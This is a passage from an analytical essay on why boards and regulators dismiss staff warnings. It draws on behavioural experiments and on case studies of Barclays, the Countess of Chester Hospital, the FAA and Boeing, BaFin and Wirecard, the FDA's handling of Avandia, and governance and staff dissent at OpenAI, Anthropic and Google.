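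Deciding as a group does not reliably stop people from persisting with a bad decision. A later review by Sleesman and colleagues (2018) covers such persistence by groups as well as individuals. Group discussion helps most when members start from different positions, but directors who appointed a chief executive together have all made the same choice. A new director might also feel bound by her colleagues' investment in the chief executive. In an experiment by Olivola (2018), described by Białek and colleagues, people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because somebody else had put time, effort and money into it.

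Legal duties probably affect how boards gather information more than how they interpret it. Delaware judges ask whether directors informed themselves and acted in good faith, so a board has good reason to hire lawyers and keep minutes. If the bias arises when directors interpret the evidence, as it did for participants in the experiments by Schultze and colleagues, a board can meet that legal standard and still be biased.

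Some researchers have recruited people who make such decisions for a living. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that past mistakes affected how far managers persisted with a later project, and that the effect of having persisted with a failing project differed from that of having abandoned a promising one. A board's handling of its present chief executive may likewise depend on whether it kept the last one too long or dismissed him too soon, a history that experiments with students usually leave out. The earlier experiment on anonymous allegations resembles a staff alarm more closely. Its participants were real audit committee members, so professional experience and legal duties evidently do not guarantee a proper investigation.

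### How people treat the bearer of bad news

A board may also dislike an employee who raises an alarm simply because the news is bad. John, Blunden and Liu (2019), in *Shooting the Messenger*, reported eleven experiments on how people see those who bring them bad news. In a preregistered laboratory experiment, participants liked the person who told them the result of a random draw less when the news was bad, even though that person had no influence over the draw.

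In their last pair of experiments, John and colleagues found that participants disliked the messenger less when they knew that the messenger meant well. An employee with a known grievance, like Lee at Regions Bank, therefore starts at a disadvantage even if all his facts are correct. But the experiments measured liking, and a director who dislikes an engineer can still have her test results checked.

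Among managers, the reaction extends to judgements about work. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) distinguishes "challenging" voice, which tries to change accepted policies or practices, from "supportive" voice, which defends them. Burris ran two experiments and a field study of 281 restaurants, a figure given in the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*. Managers rated challengers as worse performers than supporters and endorsed their ideas less often. Perceptions of loyalty and threat helped to explain both results. Some challengers in the restaurants may have been worse at their jobs or had worse ideas, but this is less likely to explain the experimental results, because the researchers controlled what the employee said.

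Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014) studied which managers react worst to staff who speak up. They surveyed 41 managers and 148 of their staff at a multinational oil company. Fradera (2014) summarised the result as showing that insecure managers were the least likely to listen to staff and act on their input. The sample of managers was small, and a manager may lack confidence for good reason. In a follow-up experiment, however, Fast and his colleagues made some participants feel less capable as managers. Those participants asked for less input, thought worse of an employee who spoke up and were less willing to follow his suggestions.

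A good relationship with the boss doesn't seem to solve the problem. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* describes research in which leaders were no more receptive to challenging messages from employees with whom they felt they had a strong relationship. Those employees were also no more likely to speak up.

The line managers in these studies were hearing criticism of their own area, so their reactions are a poor guide to how directors would react. A director usually hears criticism of someone else's work and should feel less threatened, unless the board approved the practice in question. The studies therefore explain better why a warning gets no further than a manager than why a board rejects it. The manager's reaction can still influence the board later. An employee who has challenged her boss for two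 years may have two years of poor appraisals, and if executives show these to the board, it may mistake them for independent evidence that she is unreliable.

### How protection changes what a report is worth

Legal protection should make staff more willing to report, but it can also make each report less believable. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, the manuscript of a paper published in 2020, tested this with 600 participants, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, the researchers put participants into random groups of four, made up of an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party who had no decisions to make. A round went like this:

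1. The employer learns whether her employee is productive (worth 80 points to her) or unproductive (worth 30). She then decides whether to break a rule, which earns her 50 points and harms the third party.
2. The employee decides whether to report her. He can do so even if she has done nothing wrong.
3. The prosecutor sees only whether there is a report. He can pay for an investigation, which always reveals the truth, and a guilty employer then pays a fine of 60 points.
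4. The employer decides whether to replace the employee with someone worth 70 points. A dismissed employee earns nothing that round.

An employer gains by dismissing an unproductive employee and loses by dismissing a productive one, so an unproductive employee wants protection whatever his employer has done.

Each participant played under only one set of rules. Under one set, employees had no protection. Under another, any report protected the employee from dismissal. This was a simplified form of laws that protect staff who reasonably believe they have seen wrongdoing. Under a third, a report protected the employee only if an investigation confirmed it.

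| | No protection | Any report protects | Only a confirmed report protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproductive employees who reported a guilty employer | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Productive employees who reported a guilty employer | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Unproductive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| Productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% | 5% |
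| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |
| Employers of unproductive staff who broke the rule | 38% | 39% | 20% |
| Employers of productive staff who broke the rule | 42% | 56% | 46% |

Without protection, employers dismissed 30% of productive employees who reported and only 1% of those who kept quiet. Employers lost 10 points for each of these dismissals, so some were willing to give up points to get rid of a reporter. Protection prevented such dismissals, and many more employees reported guilty employers.

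Protecting every report also produced many more false ones, and the share of reports that were true fell from 71% to 58%. An investigation gained the prosecutor 10 points if the employer was guilty and lost him 20 if she was innocent, so investigating raised his expected score only when the chance of guilt was above two-thirds. A prosecutor who cared only about his own points should therefore have investigated reports from unprotected employees and ignored those from protected ones. Most prosecutors were less selfish, and those who shared more money in a separate task investigated more reports. But the share of reports that prosecutors investigated fell from 73% in the first ten rounds to 57% in the last ten, while the rate of false reports by unproductive employees rose from 77% to 90%.

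The increase in true reports did not make up for the lost credibility. Combining the table's averages with the few investigations that prosecutors opened without a report gives a guilty employer about a 71% chance of being investigated with no protection, and about 62% when any report gave protection. Employers did not break the rule less often. Those with productive staff appeared to break it more often, but the increase was not statistically significant.

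The prosecutor ignored accurate reports even though he had no ties to the employer and no earlier decision to defend. He had only learned that reports in general had become less reliable and that checking them was expensive. A board that has received many weak complaints could become unresponsive in the same way, and staff would find it hard to distinguish this from capture.

Protecting only confirmed reports worked best in the experiment. False reports fell sharply without a significant loss of true ones, and employers with unproductive staff broke the rule about half as often as when any report gave protection. But Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend it as policy, because real whistleblowers might wait years for a court to confirm their reports, and investigators make mistakes. When the researchers let investigations miss 30% of real misconduct, employers broke the rule more often,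 although the evidence for this was statistically borderline.

The experiment probably exaggerates how many false reports protection would cause in a normal workplace. Half of its employees were almost certain to be dismissed if they stayed silent without protection, and they lost nothing by making a false report. They were not discouraged even when a false report harmed the employer, who lost 10 points if there was an investigation. Most real employees are not about to lose their jobs, and they have colleagues who would resent a false accusation. In *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, Wallmeier and Promann (2025) studied a different side effect of protection, its effect on cooperation between managers and employees. They had managers and employees play a trust game after the employee had a chance to report embezzlement.

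All reports in the Hamburg experiment also looked alike, because an employee could only report or stay silent. A real safety engineer can attach test data and name colleagues who saw the same fault, which someone inventing a complaint to save his job would struggle to do. An overseer that can tell these two kinds of report apart could protect everyone who reports and still investigate the well-documented cases promptly.

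## Official inquiries into boards and regulators

An inquiry with legal powers can establish which papers directors had in front of them, what questions they asked and whom they chose to investigate, all of which experiments can only imitate. This section uses such records for the boards of Barclays and an English hospital, and for the American aviation regulator and the German financial regulator. All four cases became public because something went wrong, so they can show how an overseer came to back executives but not how often overseers do.

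People who write inquiry reports also know how events turned out. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave people accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them the outcome. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when asked to ignore what they knew. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked some participants whether a city should pay for a flood precaution. They told others that a flood had happened and asked whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. About three-quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense, while most of the second group found the city negligent. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. The remedy is to ask what an overseer could have found out at the time, and how much effort it would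 have taken.

### Barclays and the anonymous letter

In June 2016, Barclays, a British bank, received an anonymous letter about a senior employee it had recently hired. The writer raised personal concerns about the employee and questioned how the chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with those concerns when he and the employee both worked elsewhere. Barclays treated the letter as a whistleblowing report, and its compliance staff began looking into it.

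In final notices of May 2018, two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, described what Staley did next. He asked the bank's security team to find out who had written the letter. Colleagues told him that this was inappropriate, and he dropped the matter. The following month he came to believe he was now free to pursue it, and the security team tried again, with help from an American law enforcement agency. The team never identified the author.

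The board learned of this only in early 2017. It hired an outside law firm, Simmons & Simmons, so the people investigating Staley did not report to him. The directors concluded that he had honestly but mistakenly believed he was allowed to look for the author. They reprimanded him in writing, said they would cut his bonus, and recommended his re-election, which shareholders approved.

A year later the regulators fined Staley a total of £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. They did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job. Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000, and in December 2018 New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million over the same events.

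Information asymmetry explains little of the board's decision, because an independent firm had given the directors the facts. The regulators later took much the same view of Staley's honesty, which also counts in the board's favour. The board's critics have a better case on the penalty. Staley was a subject of the letter and used the bank's security staff to hunt for its author, and Barclays would probably have been less forgiving of a branch manager. Reputational commitment is a plausible reason for the leniency. The board had dismissed the previous chief executive in July 2015 and chosen Staley that autumn, so removing him would have meant admitting a serious mistake and starting a second search for a leader in two years. But avoiding that disruption is also a legitimate reason to keep a chief executive, and the notices contain no direct evidence of which consideration moved the directors.

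In February 2020, after questions about Staley's friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, the board declared that he had been sufficiently transparent, relying heavily on his own account. He left in 2021, and in 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on his holding senior posts in finance because he had approved a misleading letter from Barclays to its regulator about the friendship. None of this could have been known in 2017, so it is not a reason to judge the decisions made then more harshly. It does suggest that this board did worse when it had to take the chief executive's word than when it paid someone to check.

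### The Countess of Chester Hospital

In 2015 and 2016, more babies than usual died on the neonatal unit of the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England, and consultants there came to suspect a nurse, Lucy Letby. She is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others.

Letby's convictions stand, but experts and lawyers dispute them. The Court of Appeal refused her permission to appeal in 2024. In 2025 an international panel led by Shoo Lee, a Canadian neonatologist, reported finding no medical evidence of deliberate harm. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a case back to the Court of Appeal, is reviewing the convictions. In July 2026 it directed the Metropolitan Police to investigate one aspect of the case, which Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* describes as an email from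 a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence. International Business Times UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports that her lawyers asked for an urgent review in November. They alleged failures of disclosure and cited reported safety concerns about the clinical work of another doctor, the prosecution expert Peter Hindmarsh.

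A public inquiry under a senior judge, Lady Justice Thirlwall, reported in September 2026 on how the hospital and others had handled the doctors' concerns, but did not examine Letby's guilt. Thirlwall concluded that earlier action would have saved some babies, which depends largely on the convictions being sound. She also concluded that the hospital should have acted on the suspicion. That conclusion does not depend on the convictions, because a hospital has to decide what to do about a suspicion before anyone knows whether it is true.

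The board's chair, Sir Duncan Nichol, described much of what the board knew in his evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2024). Stephen Brearey, one of the consultants, had taken his concerns to the director of nursing, Alison Kelly, in February 2016, and the medical director, Ian Harvey, knew of them by about March. Staff normally logged risks on the ward and passed them up to a quality and safety committee. Nobody reported Brearey's concerns this way, and neither executive took them to the committee directly.

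The chapter headings of the Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report* date the last of the babies' cases to June 2016. The directors heard of the suspicion only in July. If the convictions are sound, the executives were responsible for the delay that led to deaths. The board's delay came afterwards, but it still kept parents uninformed and postponed the one kind of inquiry that might have settled the matter.

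At first the executives treated the suspicion as something to examine. Notes of a meeting on 6 July, read out to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2024), include the aim to "test the hypotheses it is one nurse". Five days later, somebody entered the matter in a risk register as "potential damage to reputation of neonatal service and wider trust". Nichol told the inquiry that he never saw this entry and thought it inappropriate.

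On 14 July 2016, Brearey and a colleague, Ravi Jayaram, attended an extraordinary board meeting. Jayaram asked for part of what he said to be left out of the minutes, and Nichol agreed. Harvey suggested that several factors might explain the deaths. Mr Wilkie, a non-executive director, said the board had no evidence for or against an individual being responsible. The minutes also record Jayaram's reply that the only alternative was to go straight to the police, who would want hard evidence. Nichol said that this influenced him, and that with hard evidence there would have been no debate. The board accepted the executives' plan for Letby to work under supervision while outsiders reviewed the unit.

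This is circular, since the police have powers to gather evidence that a hospital lacks. Under national guidance, hospitals were to inform a designated officer at the local authority when they considered that a member of staff posed a risk to children. This test did not require hard evidence, and Nichol said nobody discussed it with him. Thirlwall said safeguarding action "does not require colleagues to be sure of guilt" (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026, *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds*).

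Wilkie, a director, was not satisfied and went to see Kelly after the meeting. The following week she told him that Letby would move off the unit. Nichol thought the paediatricians' insistence had also contributed to the change of plan, but the decision not to involve the police stood.

Executives controlled the reviews that followed. The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health did not carry out a forensic analysis. Its report did not rule Letby out, and Nichol accepted that he had missed this. Harvey asked Dr Hawdon, a neonatologist, to examine individual cases in detail, but she replied that she did not have time to do so in the depth required. Reviews like these can do little to show whether an alarm is justified, because their findings could have been much the same whether or not someone had harmed the babies.

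Letby had lodged a grievance about her treatment. By the time the board met again on 10 January 2017, it had been decided in her favour, and discussion had shifted to the consultants, who were not at the meeting. The chief executive, Tony Chambers, called their suspicion unsubstantiated and told the directors that the hospital was seeking an apology from the consultants for remarks that "border on victimisation". One director asked for assurances that the consultants would not leak the College's report. The board backed Letby's return to the unit, but she never went back. Nobody told the directors that Hawdon had been unable to do the work. Nichol called the consultants' absence a "big failure on my part", and said that he had believed what senior people told him about the consultants' behaviour without checking it.

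In April 2017 the hospital asked a barrister, Simon Medland, for an independent view. He found no evidence of a crime, but advised the hospital to call the police if the deaths remained unexplained and well-meaning people still had concerns. It did so in May, ten months after the doctors first spoke to the board. Nichol told the inquiry that he wished he had received that advice in July 2016.

Information asymmetry is the best-supported explanation here. The executives knew about Hawdon's reply and the directors did not, and Nichol said that this misled him. But he had also read the College's report without noticing the questions it left open, and he never checked whether the paediatricians had received the full report, because checking on executives "was not normal practice". He described himself and the executives as "a cohesive group" who worked on the principle of no surprises. His account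 mentions no money or favours, but the shared outlook it describes is a mild form of capture.

The executives also had a reasonable argument. Senior doctors had accused Letby, a junior employee, without direct proof, and an employer that removes someone on rumour may do that person a serious wrong. If she is innocent, the executives' doubts were correct, but they were still wrong to handle the accusation as they did, because an outside investigation in 2016 was also her best chance of clearing her name.

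The official criticism fell mostly on the executives and on outside bodies. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026) repeats the inquiry's finding of an exercise in "spin" to steer away from the police. It also says that the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals, failed to ask the right questions, and that the Royal College should have seen immediately that this was a matter for the police. In *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, Ham (2026) objects that the board escaped criticism although the governance code makes it ultimately responsible for failures of care. Ham, who has served on several health service boards, says challenge is rare because non-executives typically give three or four days a month, mostly lack clinical training, and depend on the executives for information and advice. Police are investigating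 the hospital for corporate manslaughter and three former senior managers for gross negligence manslaughter, so a court may yet examine the board's role.

### What it takes to prove that a regulator is captured

Executives don't appoint the regulators who oversee them, so an argument that regulators are captured must rest on something else. The standard account is Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Suppose a rule that keeps out competitors is worth $100 million a year to five firms and costs 50 million customers $2 each. Each firm gains $20 million a year, enough to justify paying lobbyists, while a customer who loses $2 has little reason to spend an afternoon opposing the rule. Politicians need votes and money, so they give the firms the rule.

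Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from lorries. The pattern fits the theory, but it shows only that the rules matched the interests of powerful groups, which can happen for other reasons. For example, states with many farm lorries may have needed heavy lorries more.

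Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily, often on no better evidence than that an industry liked a decision. On their definition, regulation must be consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture should therefore do three things:

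- state what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could refute;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry tried to bring this about, by means effective enough to have plausibly caused it.

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the industry's influence does harm but the regulator is still worth having. In the same book, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does because they share its background or admire its people. Cultural capture is plausible but hard to prove, because there are no payments or instructions to point to as evidence.

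### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States. It has long delegated much of the checking to manufacturers' employees, who act on its behalf while the manufacturer pays them. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply.

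The fullest account of what people knew before the crashes is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, a flight-control system, activated wrongly, and he found the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA within the company knew about the simulator result, but none of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these representatives said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

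Boeing made MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, much more powerful during development, and it asked the FAA to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know how much more powerful it had become. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. A jury acquitted the only Boeing pilot prosecutors charged.

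FAA managers did overrule their own specialists on other matters. Several specialists objected that the MAX's design did not adequately protect the rudder cables from fragments if an engine broke apart. Boeing argued that a change would be impractical at that stage, and the managers accepted this. Specialists also objected when Boeing removed some of the lightning protection from the wing of another aircraft, the 787. Boeing had already built about 40 aircraft to the new design by the time managers approved it. Neither decision contributed to the MAX crashes.

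In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, MCAS might cause 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An official could have thought the risk tolerable for a short wait, though the decision looks unforgivable in hindsight. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, 15 crashes amount to one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. About 350 aircraft flying for five months would add up to roughly 146 such years, which puts the chance of a crash in that time at about 1.5%.

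The FAA's estimate was much too low, though, as two crashes in the aircraft's first two years of service showed. It depended on assumptions about how pilots would cope, which the 2012 simulator result had called into question. If the FAA had seen that result, it would have had reason to doubt its estimate. Information asymmetry therefore explains the FAA's conduct on MCAS better than deference does.

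Shareholders sued Boeing's directors under the *Caremark* duty to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company, and Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, let the claim proceed. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors did not regularly discuss it, and that employees had no channel for taking safety concerns to the board. It also alleged that management's reports dealt mainly with production and money, and that after the first crash the directors treated it as a public relations problem and accepted the chief executive's assurance that the aircraft was safe. Zurn dismissed the claims against the officers. Her ruling that the complaint against the directors was adequate did not decide whether its allegations were true, and the directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.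 Boeing also agreed in the settlement to appoint an ombudsperson to whom staff could take concerns.

Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory that built the MAX, urged his superiors in 2018 to stop production because overworked staff were making mistakes. He wrote to Boeing's board in February 2019, weeks before the second crash. Accident investigators traced the crashes mainly to MCAS and the way people designed, approved and responded to it, not to workmanship in the factory. Pierson's warning was reasonable and deserved an answer, but the crashes can make it look more accurate than it was.

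### BaFin and Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the country's leading share index in 2018 and collapsed in June 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Its lawyer in Singapore, Pav Gill, learned in 2018 that colleagues there suspected finance staff of forging contracts. A local law firm found early evidence to support their suspicion. Wirecard's chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, who was responsible for the Asian business, then took control of the inquiry, and the company pushed Gill out. Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma published the allegations in the *Financial Times* in January 2019.

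BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, knew the substance of the concerns raised inside Wirecard and had details of documents it could request. But Munich prosecutors had also passed on a claim by Wirecard's lawyers that journalists were taking part in an attempt at extortion. BaFin already suspected that short sellers, traders who profit when a share price falls, were manipulating Wirecard's shares. On 18 February 2019 it banned new bets against the company's shares for two months, which it had never done before for a single share. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two journalists and several traders.

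BaFin asked for a check on Wirecard's accounts. German law gave that task first to a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, which had few staff and no power to compel a company to cooperate. The panel had not finished when Wirecard collapsed sixteen months later. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, and BaFin's president lost his job the following January.

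The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), in *Fast Track Peer Review* (2020), found that BaFin and the panel had each misunderstood what the other could do about suspected fraud. The panel should have examined Wirecard years earlier, and when it did, it did not properly address the allegations in the press. ESMA also had doubts about BaFin's independence, because BaFin did not know enough about its employees' holdings in companies under examination and reported to the finance ministry so often and in such detail that ministers could have influenced its work.

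ESMA reviewed only the supervision of company accounts, not the ban on short selling. It was badly placed to assess the ban because it had endorsed it in February 2019. A committee of the German parliament gave the fullest account of the decision to ban short selling in 2021. The committee heard that Germany's central bank had seen no danger to financial stability that would justify a ban.

BaFin had some grounds for suspicion, because short sellers gain from bad news whether or not it is true, and people betting against Wirecard had attacked it before. But it discounted the critics' claims as self-interested while acting, without checking, on the claims of Wirecard's executives, who had far more money at stake. Asking the banks in Asia to confirm the balances would have tested both sides' claims. A special auditor, KPMG, tried to verify the money in 2020 and could not. BaFin could have seen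 at the time that such a check was possible, because Gill's documents and the newspaper's reports were about specific contracts and payments.

### Testing the two regulators for capture

The case that Boeing had captured the FAA is strongest in the disputes over rudder cables and lightning protection. In both, the agency's specialists explained why the designs fell short of the safety level the law required, but Boeing pressed for a different answer and got it. It is harder to show that this happened repeatedly, because the committee's staff chose a few disputes out of thousands of decisions, and managers sometimes have to overrule specialists. To show a pattern, someone would have to count how often managers sided with Boeing when specialists disagreed, and then ask independent engineers who had been right. The report was also written by one party's staff, though most of the documents it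 prints are from Boeing and the FAA.

MCAS fits the definition of capture less well. Boeing acted with intent, but it did so by hiding facts, which could have deceived even a regulator with no sympathy for the company. The delegation that left the FAA with so few of its own staff checking the work is a more likely example. Manufacturers had lobbied for it, and Congress widened it by law in 2018, weeks before the first crash. If that was capture, the industry had captured Congress. Delegation also has a legitimate defence, since the FAA could not afford enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. Any capture here would be weak, because flying on large American airliners had become extraordinarily safe under the same regulator.

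BaFin's decisions departed further from the public interest than the FAA's did, because the public needed accurate accounts and BaFin protected a fraudulent company from the people exposing it. Wirecard sought this protection, and its extortion story plausibly caused the short-selling ban. But Wirecard was a single company that got its way by deceit, and the short sellers BaFin acted against also belonged to the financial industry. BaFin employees traded Wirecard's shares, and BaFin later reported one of them to prosecutors on suspicion of insider dealing. Their conduct was disgraceful, but nobody has shown that it influenced the ban. The case would fit Kwak's concept of cultural capture if BaFin officials took pride in a rare German technology success, or if the agency had plenty of practice at pursuing market manipulators and little at questioning a company's accounts.

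BaFin's stake in its own reputation probably made matters worse. Filing a criminal complaint two months after the ban made it harder for BaFin to admit later that the journalists were right. It still did not withdraw the complaint when the *Financial Times* published Wirecard's internal documents that October.

### An alarm that later evidence did not bear out

Managers who overrule a specialist are sometimes right. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argued in 2007 that the agency should withdraw Avandia, a diabetes drug made by GlaxoSmithKline, because it caused heart attacks. He had good grounds, since two outside researchers, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski, had analyzed many small trials and estimated that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher among patients taking the drug.

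The FDA took the dispute to a committee of outside experts, who heard Graham argue his case in public and voted 22 to 1 to keep Avandia on the market. He argued his case again in 2010 with new data. This time 12 of 33 experts favoured withdrawal, and most of the rest wanted warnings or restrictions. The FDA's leaders again declined to withdraw the drug, but they restricted it severely and ordered GlaxoSmithKline to have independent researchers re-examine its largest safety trial, patient by patient. The researchers, from Duke University, found no higher risk of heart attack than with standard drugs. The FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013.

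Graham was therefore probably wrong about heart attacks, and the FDA was right not to withdraw the drug on that basis. The restrictions also meant that patients who might have done well on Avandia went without it for three years. But Graham had good reason to be suspicious of the company, GlaxoSmithKline, which pleaded guilty in 2012 to withholding safety data on Avandia from the FDA. The argument continued in 2020, when a re-analysis of patient records in the *BMJ* again found more heart trouble overall among people taking the drug. Most of the increase was in heart failure, which the label already warned of, and there was no clear increase in heart attacks.

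## Staff dissent at AI companies, 2018 to 2026

The large AI companies employ people to look for dangers in their products, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, also have unusual oversight bodies above their executives. These bodies should be among the overseers most likely to welcome a safety warning from staff.

### What the overseers can do

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation says its board's Safety and Security Committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The committee can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even when the company's own rules would allow the release. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, included this power in the terms on which she accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Those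 terms also require the company's directors to consider only the charity's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions.

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member, so he helped oversee his own decisions until he left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, then became chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. After the restructuring, those three also sat on the company's board with Altman, so they may have to judge decisions they helped make. Kolter did not join that board, but he attends its meetings as an observer and has a right to the safety information its directors get.

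In 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on making advanced AI do what people intend. He can judge a technical report without an executive to explain it, which few part-time directors can do. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

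The committee can use these powers only on matters it hears about. A right to see the same information as the company's directors does not help much if executives tell the directors little, as allegedly happened at Blue Bell.

Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors, and the number they elect is designed to grow into a majority. The trustees can't halt a model themselves, but they can choose directors who might. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Christiano was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024 for his government job. A small circle of AI safety experts thus supplies overseers to both companies, and many of the dissenting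 staff come from the same circle. These overseers could as easily share the dissenters' outlook as the executives'.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, which gives them powers over OpenAI that they lack over Anthropic. They can demand documents and go to court if the OpenAI Foundation neglects its mission. Neither owes their job to OpenAI, but they have no staff inside the company, so they rely on what OpenAI, its employees and the press tell them.

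### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google agreed to help the US Defense Department use AI to identify objects in drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. After employees found out, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter in spring 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned.

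In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Google still finished the contracted work and said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

The letter contained almost nothing Pichai didn't already know. Its signers objected on principle, and their protest raised the prospect of losing AI specialists whom other companies badly wanted. Giving way also cost little. Executives had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. Leaked emails later showed that executives hoped for as much as $250 million a year, but even that would have been about 0.2% of the parent company's 2017 revenue. The board played no visible part in the decision.

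Staff had much less success opposing Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins at its offices, and it kept the contract. By then Google had laid off thousands of people, there were far fewer protesters, and more money was involved. In February 2025 Google also dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Google may have sincerely changed its mind in both cases, but if it made the pledge mainly to retain staff, it had less reason to keep the pledge once staff had less power.

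### OpenAI removes and restores its chief executive

In November 2023 the board of the OpenAI charity did act on a senior employee's warning about the chief executive, Altman. Three of its six members were executives: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were outsiders. Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" in a 52-page memo to the outsiders, and he wrote another memo about Brockman.

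Sutskever's account became public two years later, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and had kept it from the full board because he expected Altman to find a way to bury it. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned.

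On 17 November the board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Fortune (2024) describes Sutskever as the leader of the effort to remove him. The outside directors had heard the case against Altman directly from senior staff, who knew more than any director could learn from a board paper. But Sutskever was also a director and cast one of the four votes, so he was not an ordinary whistleblower. The accusation was serious and rested heavily on two colleagues, yet the board commissioned no independent inquiry before acting on it.

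The board's decision to remove Altman lasted five days. Brockman and several other important employees resigned within hours, and Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, appeared to have had no warning. More than 730 people then threatened to join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman, according to Allwork.Space (2023). The threat was serious because OpenAI had only about 770 staff at the time and its value lay in its researchers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had promised a job to anyone who wanted to leave, and Fortune (2023) credits the threatened exodus with ending the dispute.

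The signatures are poor evidence about Altman, because most of the signers had never seen the memo. They complained in their letter that they had asked the board for specific facts and received no written evidence. The crisis also endangered a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, from which many of them stood to make a great deal of money. Sutskever himself signed, and said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

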